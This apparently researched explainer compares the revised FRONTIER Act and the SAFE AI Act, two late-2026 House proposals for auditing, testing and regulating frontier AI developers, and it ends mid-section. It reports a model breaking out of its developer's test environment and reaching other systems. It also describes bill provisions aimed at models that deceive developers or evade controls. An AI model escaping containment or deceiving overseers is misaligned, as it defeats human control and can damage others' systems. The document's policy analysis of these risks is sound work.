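# The two House proposals of November 2026 for overseeing frontier AI companies: the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

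## How the House came to have two proposals

On November 19, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives published two separate plans for federal oversight of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced in July with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Reps. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by draft text on December 2.

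Neither proposal is law. Both would require the companies to explain how they manage the worst risks of their models, report serious incidents and let someone else check their work. They differ on who does the checking and what the government may do with the results. Both also respond to a dispute that began in June over a much larger bill that Trahan helped write.

### Models, developers and the office that tests them

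A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The company that builds it is a frontier developer. Each bill sets its own test for which developers it covers, usually a financial one. The June bill put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Few companies meet that test. A hospital or bank that only uses a chatbot would have no duties under these provisions, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

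These lawmakers are concerned with catastrophes rather than the everyday faults of chatbots. The June bill defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. It included risks from a company's internal use of a model, which matters because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

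The federal government already tests such models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has testing agreements with developers and evaluates models before their release. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, a separate House bill would build on these agreements and evaluations by having CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own.

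CAISI has no law of its own, so an administration can rename or close it without asking Congress, and one has already renamed it. That is why the June bill set out to establish CAISI in law, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

### Floors, ceilings and the stages of a bill

Much of the disagreement is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more, and many do. If Congress had made it a ceiling, they could not. A federal AI safety law could set either a floor or a ceiling, and the choice has immediate consequences because California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models.

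It also helps to know what sort of document each group has published, because press coverage tends to call all of them "bills".

An outline lists what the sponsors intend but contains no statutory language, so a lawyer cannot say exactly whom it would bind or how a court would interpret it. A section-by-section summary is more detailed because it explains each part of a bill in order, but it is written in ordinary prose and is not the legal text.

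A discussion draft contains statutory language but has no legal standing. Its sponsors publish it to collect comments before they commit themselves. LawAI, a research group that works on AI law, described the June bill in those terms. The front page of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has the words "DISCUSSION DRAFT" in brackets and blanks for the bill's number and purpose.

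A bill formally begins when a member introduces it, after which it gets a number and goes to one or more committees. A committee that wants to advance the bill holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills never get out of committee. If one does, the House leadership decides whether the full House will vote on it, and the Senate and the president must still agree before it becomes law.

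### June: one very large draft

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a bill preempting state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the motive was the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattack and defense.

The two released the Great American AI Act (from here on, the June draft) on June 4, 2026, with a joint op-ed in Bloomberg Law. They argued there that a law for a technology like this would last only "if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Four colleagues joined them, Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana.

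Illinois lawmakers had just passed their frontier-model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

The draft ran to 269 pages, but only its first title covered frontier models. That title would have required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), and respond when something goes wrong. Each large developer would have had to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed through CAISI, to check its compliance twice a year. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk. Violations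 could have cost up to $1 million a day. The title would also have protected employees and contractors who reported wrongdoing.

The draft would have given CAISI a director, $100 million a year for three years, and permission to pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. CAISI would have evaluated American and foreign models and written voluntary standards. Its authorities would have expired three years after enactment, as would the draft's best-known provision, a freeze on state laws that regulate the development of AI models. A future Congress would therefore have had to renew both at about the same time or let them lapse.

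The rest of the draft was a collection of AI policy in general:

- On work, it set up a research hub in the Labor Department to study what AI does to jobs, sought better data from layoff notices, and paid for AI-literacy courses and scholarships.
- On cybersecurity, it extended through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability.
- On research, it wrote into law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation leads, and ordered a public-private testbed for AI.
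- It set penalties for certain financial crimes committed with the help of AI, and for using AI to impersonate a federal official.

The draft package had something for many members, but it also drew objections from both parties and from industry. Peters, who backed the draft, called it "an encouraging first step" but conceded that it would not address every problem, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft fell short. On the right, Rep. Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported the effort in general but disliked the audits, which it thought could expose trade secrets.

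Preemption drew the angriest replies. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft takes the floor that states had built and "turns it into a federal ceiling". His group had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft came out.

### July: a smaller bill and an escaped model

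The sponsors responded by cutting the draft down. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925, with the same five colleagues as original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It dropped the workforce hub and the rest of the general AI policy and kept the part on frontier developers, whose duties varied by company size. A new Commerce Department officer, instead of CAISI, would license the auditors.

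The sponsors went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which the online essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed out is fast for Congress on any subject. The cuts also won over some doubters. In reactions carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, credited the sponsors with narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Purser had been concerned about the June draft and still wanted changes. The sponsors still wanted a single national rule. Their summary presented uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

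The July bill came out in the same week as an accident that helped its cause. In the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Houchin did not name a company, but the description fits what the trade press soon called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after the maker of ChatGPT and a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

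The incident was awkward for legislators because most proposals for AI safety law, including the June draft, rely heavily on testing what a model can do under controlled conditions before deciding whether to release it. In this case the controlled conditions failed, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have come too late.

The July bill addressed the problem through incident reporting. Its official summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident. It also counts cases outside a designed evaluation in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. But incidents are reported only after they happen, and Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover containment itself, meaning the measures that keep a model inside the environment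 where its developer has put it. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that by August 24 he was pressing for new language on containment and for a markup in September.

### Autumn: stalled bills, an election and two releases

Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House had not voted on the July bill by then, and there is only thin evidence that a committee had approved it. Saxena's subheading mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements for advanced AI developers, which sounds a lot like that bill, but Subramanyam had still been asking for a markup three weeks earlier.

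The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Within days of the elections, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

After the election, Obernolte, the July bill's lead sponsor, was about to join the minority, while Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was about to join the majority. Trahan therefore had less need to compromise on state laws to win Republican support. The election made a revision on Democratic terms more practical, but it can't be said to have caused the November revision, since complaints about the earlier texts had been building since June.

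Trahan published that revision on November 19 as a section-by-section summary and promised the full bill text later. The announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, came from Trahan alone and referred to "her updated" FRONTIER Act.

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline the same day. In their announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs alluded to the summer's accident, saying that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also cited recent AI incidents, along with warnings from experts. Maloy made a more conservative case, arguing that developers should be able to show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use, and that Utah should keep the right to set its own safeguards.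 Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", the reverse of Carson's complaint about the June draft.

Beyer said that the three were still taking advice on the text from experts and from the committees that would handle the bill. On December 2 they released a discussion draft in statutory language. Beyer's announcement called it the boldest and most comprehensive legislation on frontier AI safety to date.

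### Where the texts stood in early December 2026

The July bill is the only one of these documents that has been formally introduced, and Trahan has since set out to change it.

| Document | Published | What exists | Formally introduced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft (Great American AI Act) | June 4 | Discussion draft, 269 pages | No; its frontier-model part became the July bill |
| July bill (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925) | July 23 | Full bill text | Yes |
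| Revised FRONTIER Act | November 19 | Section-by-section summary; full text promised | No |
| SAFE AI Act, outline | November 19 | Outline | No |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | December 2 | Draft text for comment | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the newer of the two November proposals but the more complete, because its draft text is public, while the revised FRONTIER Act so far exists only as a description.

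The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then, including H.R. 9925, will expire. If a proposal does not pass in the few weeks left, its sponsors will have to introduce it in the new Congress under a new number, and they can change the text first.

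## The revised FRONTIER Act: outside auditors under a new Commerce office

Most of Trahan's November revision was already in the July bill, including the private auditors. The revision changes what the auditors can see, who chooses them, what the companies must report and who in Commerce is in charge.

### Three sizes of developer

The July bill sorted companies first by the computing used to train their models and then by their finances. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Two financial tests then identify the bigger companies. Both cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates, so a small lab in a rich corporate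 group can be placed in a high tier.

The tiers and their main duties, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets them out, were these:

| Tier in the July bill | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration |
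| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it. In a statement in the July announcement, Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the spending test as a way to reach "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and to leave startups alone (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

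The June draft based its main duties on revenue alone, so a well-funded lab with no customers could have trained frontier models with few obligations. The July bill partly fixed this with a bottom tier that has no revenue test, so such a lab would have to report incidents. But the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A company that has sold almost nothing could spend $10 billion on its models and still fall in the bottom tier, which requires neither a safety framework nor an auditor.

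### What the companies would owe

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Under the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the framework must cover the risk assessment, weight security and incident response that the June draft asked for, as well as how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company chooses its own danger thresholds. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and the bill leaves open how demanding they would be.

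Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report would give the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. A company could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain each redaction and send Commerce the full version.

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. The 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. For the report itself, the bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and leaves any further requirements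 to regulation. Every three months, large developers would also send Commerce a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they agreed on another schedule.

Large developers would have to register too, and could not lawfully build or run a frontier model without a current filing. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or who did in the previous five years. Commerce would publish the list of companies that had filed.

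The July bill left out the June draft's whistleblower protection. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Brad Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. That is slightly overstated, since any member of the public, including an employee, can use the bill's confidential channel for incident reports. However, the channel is for safety incidents, which are only some of the possible violations, and none of the bill's nine sections is about protecting an employee's job after they make a report.

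### How the private audits would work

The July bill has two kinds of audit with different purposes. The yearly compliance audit of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no federal license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

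An IVO would assess whether the promises were good enough in the first place. This is the more ambitious assessment, and only the very large developers would have to undergo it. To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up as models change. Commerce would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

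An IVO would report at least every six months, sending the same report to Commerce and the company at the same time, which would prevent the company from negotiating the findings before the government sees them. The company would then have 14 days to describe in writing how it will address any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By day 30, the company would have to send Commerce a summary of the findings that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

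If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. Commerce can demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

The weak point is the standard that the IVO applies. The IVO has to judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard sets no fixed limit on risk. A model expected to speed up medical research could pass with a higher chance of disaster than one that writes advertising copy. There is no agreed way to estimate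 either the benefits or the risk of a new model, so two competent IVOs could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

### Who chooses the auditor

Under the July version of the bill, a very large developer had to "retain" an IVO and could choose any licensed one. Credit ratings worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that graded their securities. An agency known for strictness could expect less business. With perhaps a handful of very large developers to serve, an IVO that lost one client could lose a large part of its income.

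The July draft included safeguards for the independence of IVOs. Commerce would write conflict-of-interest rules and require IVOs to disclose their funding sources. The lead assessor would have to sign a certificate that the IVO had no conflicts. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent of the industry they were. That report would be useful, but it would arrive after any loss of independence had begun.

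The bill also discouraged IVOs from keeping quiet about problems to please their clients. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to fall short of acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the failing and recommended an adequate correction that the company hadn't carried out.

However, the bill would have made a licensed IVO immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception was willful misconduct causing death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for this immunity is that few organizations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it would make losing its license almost the only penalty an IVO faced, and a regulator with few IVOs to choose from may be reluctant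 to revoke a license.

### What changed in November

Trahan's most important change to the audits is that the government would assign the evaluators. This would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator and IVOs from winning business by being lenient. It only partly addresses the biggest flaw in the July design, though. If the companies still pay the fees, the IVOs will still depend on the industry as a whole for income, and their staff may hope to work for the companies later. The way the government makes the assignments also matters, because an official who wanted to go easy on a company could assign it a lenient evaluator.

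Trahan would also guarantee evaluators access, on which the July bill was already fairly strong. It gave an IVO timely access on request to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and a company that refused faced fines. The company could impose "reasonable security protocols", and the IVO had to describe any material limits on its access in its report. The wording of the full bill will determine what the guarantee adds, but it could explicitly cover the model itself, which the July list doesn't mention. An evaluator that can question staff and read records may still miss what the model can do if it can't test a version with the safeguards switched off.

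A third change requires evaluators to recommend corrections. The July text required each report to include "any corrective actions recommended", which an IVO could read as permission to recommend none, although the license rule gave it a strong incentive to recommend corrections. The new duty removes that ambiguity. It also creates a written record of what the company knew and when, which would help a regulator considering a corrective order, or a court.

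The revision widens incident reporting in three ways, each addressing a gap in the July definition of a critical safety incident.

- **Near misses.** Apart from loss of control and deception, the July definition covered only unauthorized access to a model's weights and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A thief who tried to steal the weights and failed at the last barrier would not have triggered a report. Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes.
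- **Models that deceive their developers.** The July bill already counted deception, but only where it materially raised catastrophic risk. That condition left a company free to decide that a worrying episode wasn't quite worrying enough. A broader trigger takes some of that discretion away.
- **Incidents that a developer should have known about.** Because the July clock started only when the company learned the facts, a company with poor monitoring would have had less to report than a careful one. The new standard means that failing to look is no longer a defense.

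The "should have known" standard probably matters most of the three. Many of these incidents would happen inside the company, where no outsider could see them. If companies had to report only the incidents they knew about, they would have less reason to monitor for them, and the law depends on that monitoring. Models under test misbehave often, so if every blocked attempt to get around a restriction counts as a near miss, the wider rules could bring Commerce far more reports than its staff can read. The number of reports will depend heavily on how the final text defines "near miss."

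### The Office of AI Security

Those reports would go to a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. The July bill gave the job to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed without Senate confirmation. That official would have written the rules, licensed the IVOs and received the incident reports.

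The new title is a rank lower, but the position is in some respects stronger. Senate confirmation would let senators question a nominee about ties to the AI companies, which matters more now that the government would choose each company's evaluator. But a Senate that disliked the law could leave the post empty, and the July bill allowed only 180 days after enactment for three sets of rules, including those for licensing IVOs.

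Funding could be the bigger constraint. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year. The official summary of the July bill mentions no funding for the new Under Secretary, and the bill's fees on large developers would cover only the cost of registration. An office that assigns evaluators, judges their methods and reads near-miss reports will need technical staff who could earn far more at the companies they oversee.

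### Trahan's case

When the July bill came out, Trahan argued that Americans "deserve confidence that the most powerful models are being developed responsibly". She said the bill would provide that confidence through "commonsense transparency and independent oversight" of the largest developers, without slowing innovation. It would also give companies a "single, clear national standard to build on", she said.

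The November revision drops that offer, since it leaves stronger state laws in place. The case for outside scrutiny remains. By early December, Trahan was arguing in an op-ed that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the AI guardrails voters want (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### A threshold that may miss the models it is for

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These models don't meet the July bill's definition of a frontier model.

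Anthropic would probably still be covered, because one model above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that at least one was above it. But nearly all the duties attach to particular models. The safety framework has to cover each of the company's "frontier models", the transparency report is due when a frontier model is released, and the incident report concerns an incident involving one. If a Claude model below the line broke out of its test environment, the bill would not require Anthropic to tell anyone. A competitor that kept all its models below the line would have no duties under the bill, however capable the models were.

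The July bill made this hard to fix. Commerce would have to review the threshold at least every two years and could change it by regulation, but could only raise it. The drafters seem to have been thinking of cheaper hardware, which lets more companies reach a given amount of computing and would gradually bring developers of unremarkable models under the bill. They overlooked the possibility that better training methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing. Oddly, the bill requires Commerce to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when it sets the threshold, but officials could not lower it even if they concluded that they should.

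If the full text of the revised act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and the one-way adjustment, that is a serious defect that affects the rest of the bill. Even evaluators with perfect access and complete independence can't assess a model that the law doesn't cover. Letting Commerce lower the threshold would help. A test based on what a model can do would fit the purpose better, though somebody would have to run it before knowing whether the law applied.

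### Are private auditors enough?

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of three current proposals for regulating frontier AI, saying it has "no binding federal safety standards". The other two are the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Without a federal rule on how safe a model must be, a company can carry on even after an IVO reports that it is doing badly.

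The official July summary mostly supports this description, except that the minimum requirements for safety frameworks would be binding federal rules, and a company that broke its own framework would be breaking the law. But these rules govern the company's plans and procedures. The IVO applies the test of acceptable risk when it writes its report. The July bill has fines for refusing access, missing a deadline and misleading Commerce about an assessment, but its section on IVOs has none for leaving a recommended correction undone. A company could answer every report on time and fix nothing without violating that section, at least until the danger became imminent.

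ARI had made the related complaint that the July bill left the decision to release a dangerous model to the developer, which has a strong incentive to release it. Carson acknowledged that the government could halt a deployment afterward but thought this was no reason to take the first decision lightly.

The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to write the missing standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" when the technology is hard to measure and changes quickly. He preferred a competitive market of verifiers. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly argued that IVOs let oversight adapt in a way that static rules can't. Both statements appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the July bill from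 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so they are advocacy. But the argument has some independent support. In a critique of a different blueprint for federal AI law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

That finding is a problem for both sides, because if the methods don't exist, a federal standard written now would be guesswork, and private evaluators would have no better methods than government ones. The advantage of IVOs is that several organizations could try different approaches while Commerce watched which ones worked. If the government assigns evaluators, they no longer compete for clients, which weakens the part of Freedman's argument that relies on competition. Assignment is probably still better, because companies would have little reason to choose strict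 evaluators.

Carson warned that the private market "will take years to set up", and the July deadlines support this. Commerce had six months to write the licensing rules. After it licensed the first IVO with room for a client, a very large developer had a year to hire one, and the first report could take six months more. Even if Commerce had issued the first license on the same day as the rules, a company could have waited about two years before anyone assessed its safety measures under the act. However, Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, the White House's AI task force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, so some auditors may have clients well before Congress acts.

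The reply is persuasive against putting detailed technical standards into a statute today, but much less so against letting Commerce set binding standards later, as the methods improve. A law could use private evaluators and still give Commerce that authority. Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but it would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

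## The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators and binding safety standards

The December discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards that frontier models must meet, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. Government evaluators would test the models inside the companies that build them. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current proposals and the first bill to deal directly with how fast companies develop AI.

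### From the outline to the draft

The November outline sounded more modest. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office listed safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from frontier labs, with "strong government oversight and due process". Jacobs added civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Much of this could have described the July bill, apart from the promise to leave stronger state laws alone.

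According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft that followed 13 days later is more ambitious. Besides the standards and the evaluators, it would let CAISI limit the pace of development and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. The November announcement promised "federal safety requirements" but didn't mention resident evaluators, limits on pace, or liability. The sponsors may have planned all of this from the start and left it out of a short announcement.

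The announcement also gave no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending to show which companies the act covers, referring only to "frontier labs" and "frontier models". The choice of threshold matters because one based on computing power alone, like the July bill's, would miss efficient but capable models.

The SAFE AI Act may be aimed at companies similar to those covered by an earlier bill from two of its sponsors. Jacobs and Maloy introduced the ATOMIC Act, on testing AI models for nuclear risks, on July 29. That bill would apply to major developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, according to the Deseret News (2026). The SAFE AI Act probably couldn't cover many more companies, because the government would have to find evaluators for each one.

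### The sponsors' case

Jacobs argued in November that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The comparison with other industries is fair, but the draft goes further than the rules for some of them. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration mostly reviews the data. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would run tests themselves.

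Beyer has mostly argued that regulation is urgent. In September he led a bipartisan push in the House for immediate regulation, citing cyberattacks and national security (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, 2026). In November he said that Congress had to act "swiftly" but also "get it right".

Maloy argues for the bill differently, which matters because she is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three proposals. In her November statement, she described it as a way to give companies "clear rules" and bring in "an outside set of eyes to check their work", while leaving Utah free to write its own safeguards. A conservative can support all of that without wanting a large new regulator. She didn't mention slowing AI down, and the draft's limits on the pace of development fit her argument less well than the testing does.

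Her interest in testing comes partly from national security. The ATOMIC Act would have the Department of Energy's national laboratories test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their own safety guardrails or behave deceptively, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The laboratories would also develop ways to reduce the risks they found. "Right now, we've got AI technology growing and developing very quickly," Maloy said of the bill, in remarks carried by KSL NewsRadio. She pointed out that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating risks to highly classified information, work that the bill would formalize.

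The need for classified knowledge is also a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's choice of government evaluators. To judge whether a model has correctly answered a question about nuclear weapon design, a tester needs to know the correct answer. The government keeps that answer secret, so most private auditors couldn't run the test properly.

### Standards for the model itself

Under the July bill, a company could write an excellent safety framework, follow it fully and still end up with a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would also require the model to meet the government's standards.

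Jacobs said the proposal was "built to adapt as the technology changes". That fits with having officials set the standards, since they can revise a rule without going back to Congress. But unless a statute provides otherwise, a federal agency has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them before the final rule can bind anyone, which often takes a year or more.

Deciding what the standards would contain is the harder problem. In its critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology complained that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence", with steps that can't start until others are finished. The SAFE AI Act's standards would also have to be developed in sequence. Officials can't enforce a limit on how much a model may help someone make a nerve agent until they can reliably measure that help,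 and for that they need scientists who know the chemistry and enough access to the model to test it.

The SAFE AI Act has an advantage here because its evaluators would work for the government that writes the standards, and could tell the drafters what they can measure. The first standards could be crude and cover only a few dangers, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, where the government already has experts.

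Standards written by officials also depend on who the officials are. An administration that disliked regulation could write standards that every existing model passes, and one that was feuding with a company could write a standard that the company's models would fail. Private evaluators don't change with each election, though they have their own conflicts of interest.

### Testing inside the companies

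Hashim and colleagues describe a system in which government evaluators, working inside the company, would test a new model before the company's own staff could use it and again before its public release. If the model seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce could block the release.

The test before internal use is the more unusual of the two. A company may use a new model on its own code and research long before any customer sees it, and the model may have access to valuable systems meanwhile. The July bill dealt with this period mainly through reports, including a summary of the risks every three months. The SAFE AI Act would require the company to have the model tested before using it internally.

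It is less clear that this would have prevented the July accident. Houchin says the AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, which suggests the trouble began during a test. A law that requires more testing of more dangerous models also creates more chances for such an escape. The standards would therefore have to cover the environment where the evaluators work, including its connections to the internet and to the company's other systems. Subramanyam's proposed containment language for the FRONTIER Act is aimed at the same problem.

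The definition of internal deployment will matter too. Developers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout training, so if every trial counts as deployment, the evaluators will hold up ordinary research. But if only a formal launch to all staff counts, a small team could use a powerful model for months without a test.

Other industries have inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants, and bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks. Someone who works in the building every day notices things that a visitor with an appointment will miss, such as a team that has stopped filing reports or a safeguard that everyone switches off. But inspectors may come to see things as the company does, or hope to get a job there. Rotating them between companies helps, though each new evaluator then has to learn an unfamiliar system.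 Companies will also worry about trade secrets, a concern NetChoice had already raised about the private audits in the June draft, especially if a government evaluator moves from one developer to its competitor.

CAISI would also need far more people, because the SAFE AI Act requires government staff to do the evaluations rather than supervise the evaluators, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million in June 2026, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Divided among six companies, that is $2.5 million each, perhaps enough for ten well-paid specialists per company if CAISI did nothing else. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act without more funding, the tests would probably be superficial or the queues long.

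Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for evaluations exists yet, so the government has to do them at first. If a healthy market develops, the government could gradually hand the work over to private firms it has approved. This argument for starting with the government is more convincing than a claim that government evaluators are always better. It also suggests that the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act could describe two stages of the same system.

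### Outside auditors and reports

Maloy's "outside set of eyes" could refer to government evaluators or to private auditors. The largest companies may soon have private auditors anyway, because of the White House's December 31 deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as the companies that have agreed to the deadline. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

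Private auditors would be useful alongside government evaluators if they did different work, since repeating the same tests would waste scarce experts. A test shows what a model can do at a particular time. Between tests, an auditor can check whether the company is following its safety framework, protecting the weights and reporting what it should. An auditor could also give a second opinion if the government's evaluators passed a model too easily, for political reasons or because they were overworked.

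The SAFE AI Act, as announced in November, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, but the announcement didn't set a reporting deadline or define an incident. The definition matters as much as it does in the FRONTIER Act, where it determines whether a near miss counts as an incident. On-site evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide an incident, but they couldn't watch every experiment, so CAISI would still rely on the company for most of its information.

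### Limits on the pace of development

The draft's most ambitious provisions, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, would let CAISI require a company to "specify" limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them, and to stay within those limits. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

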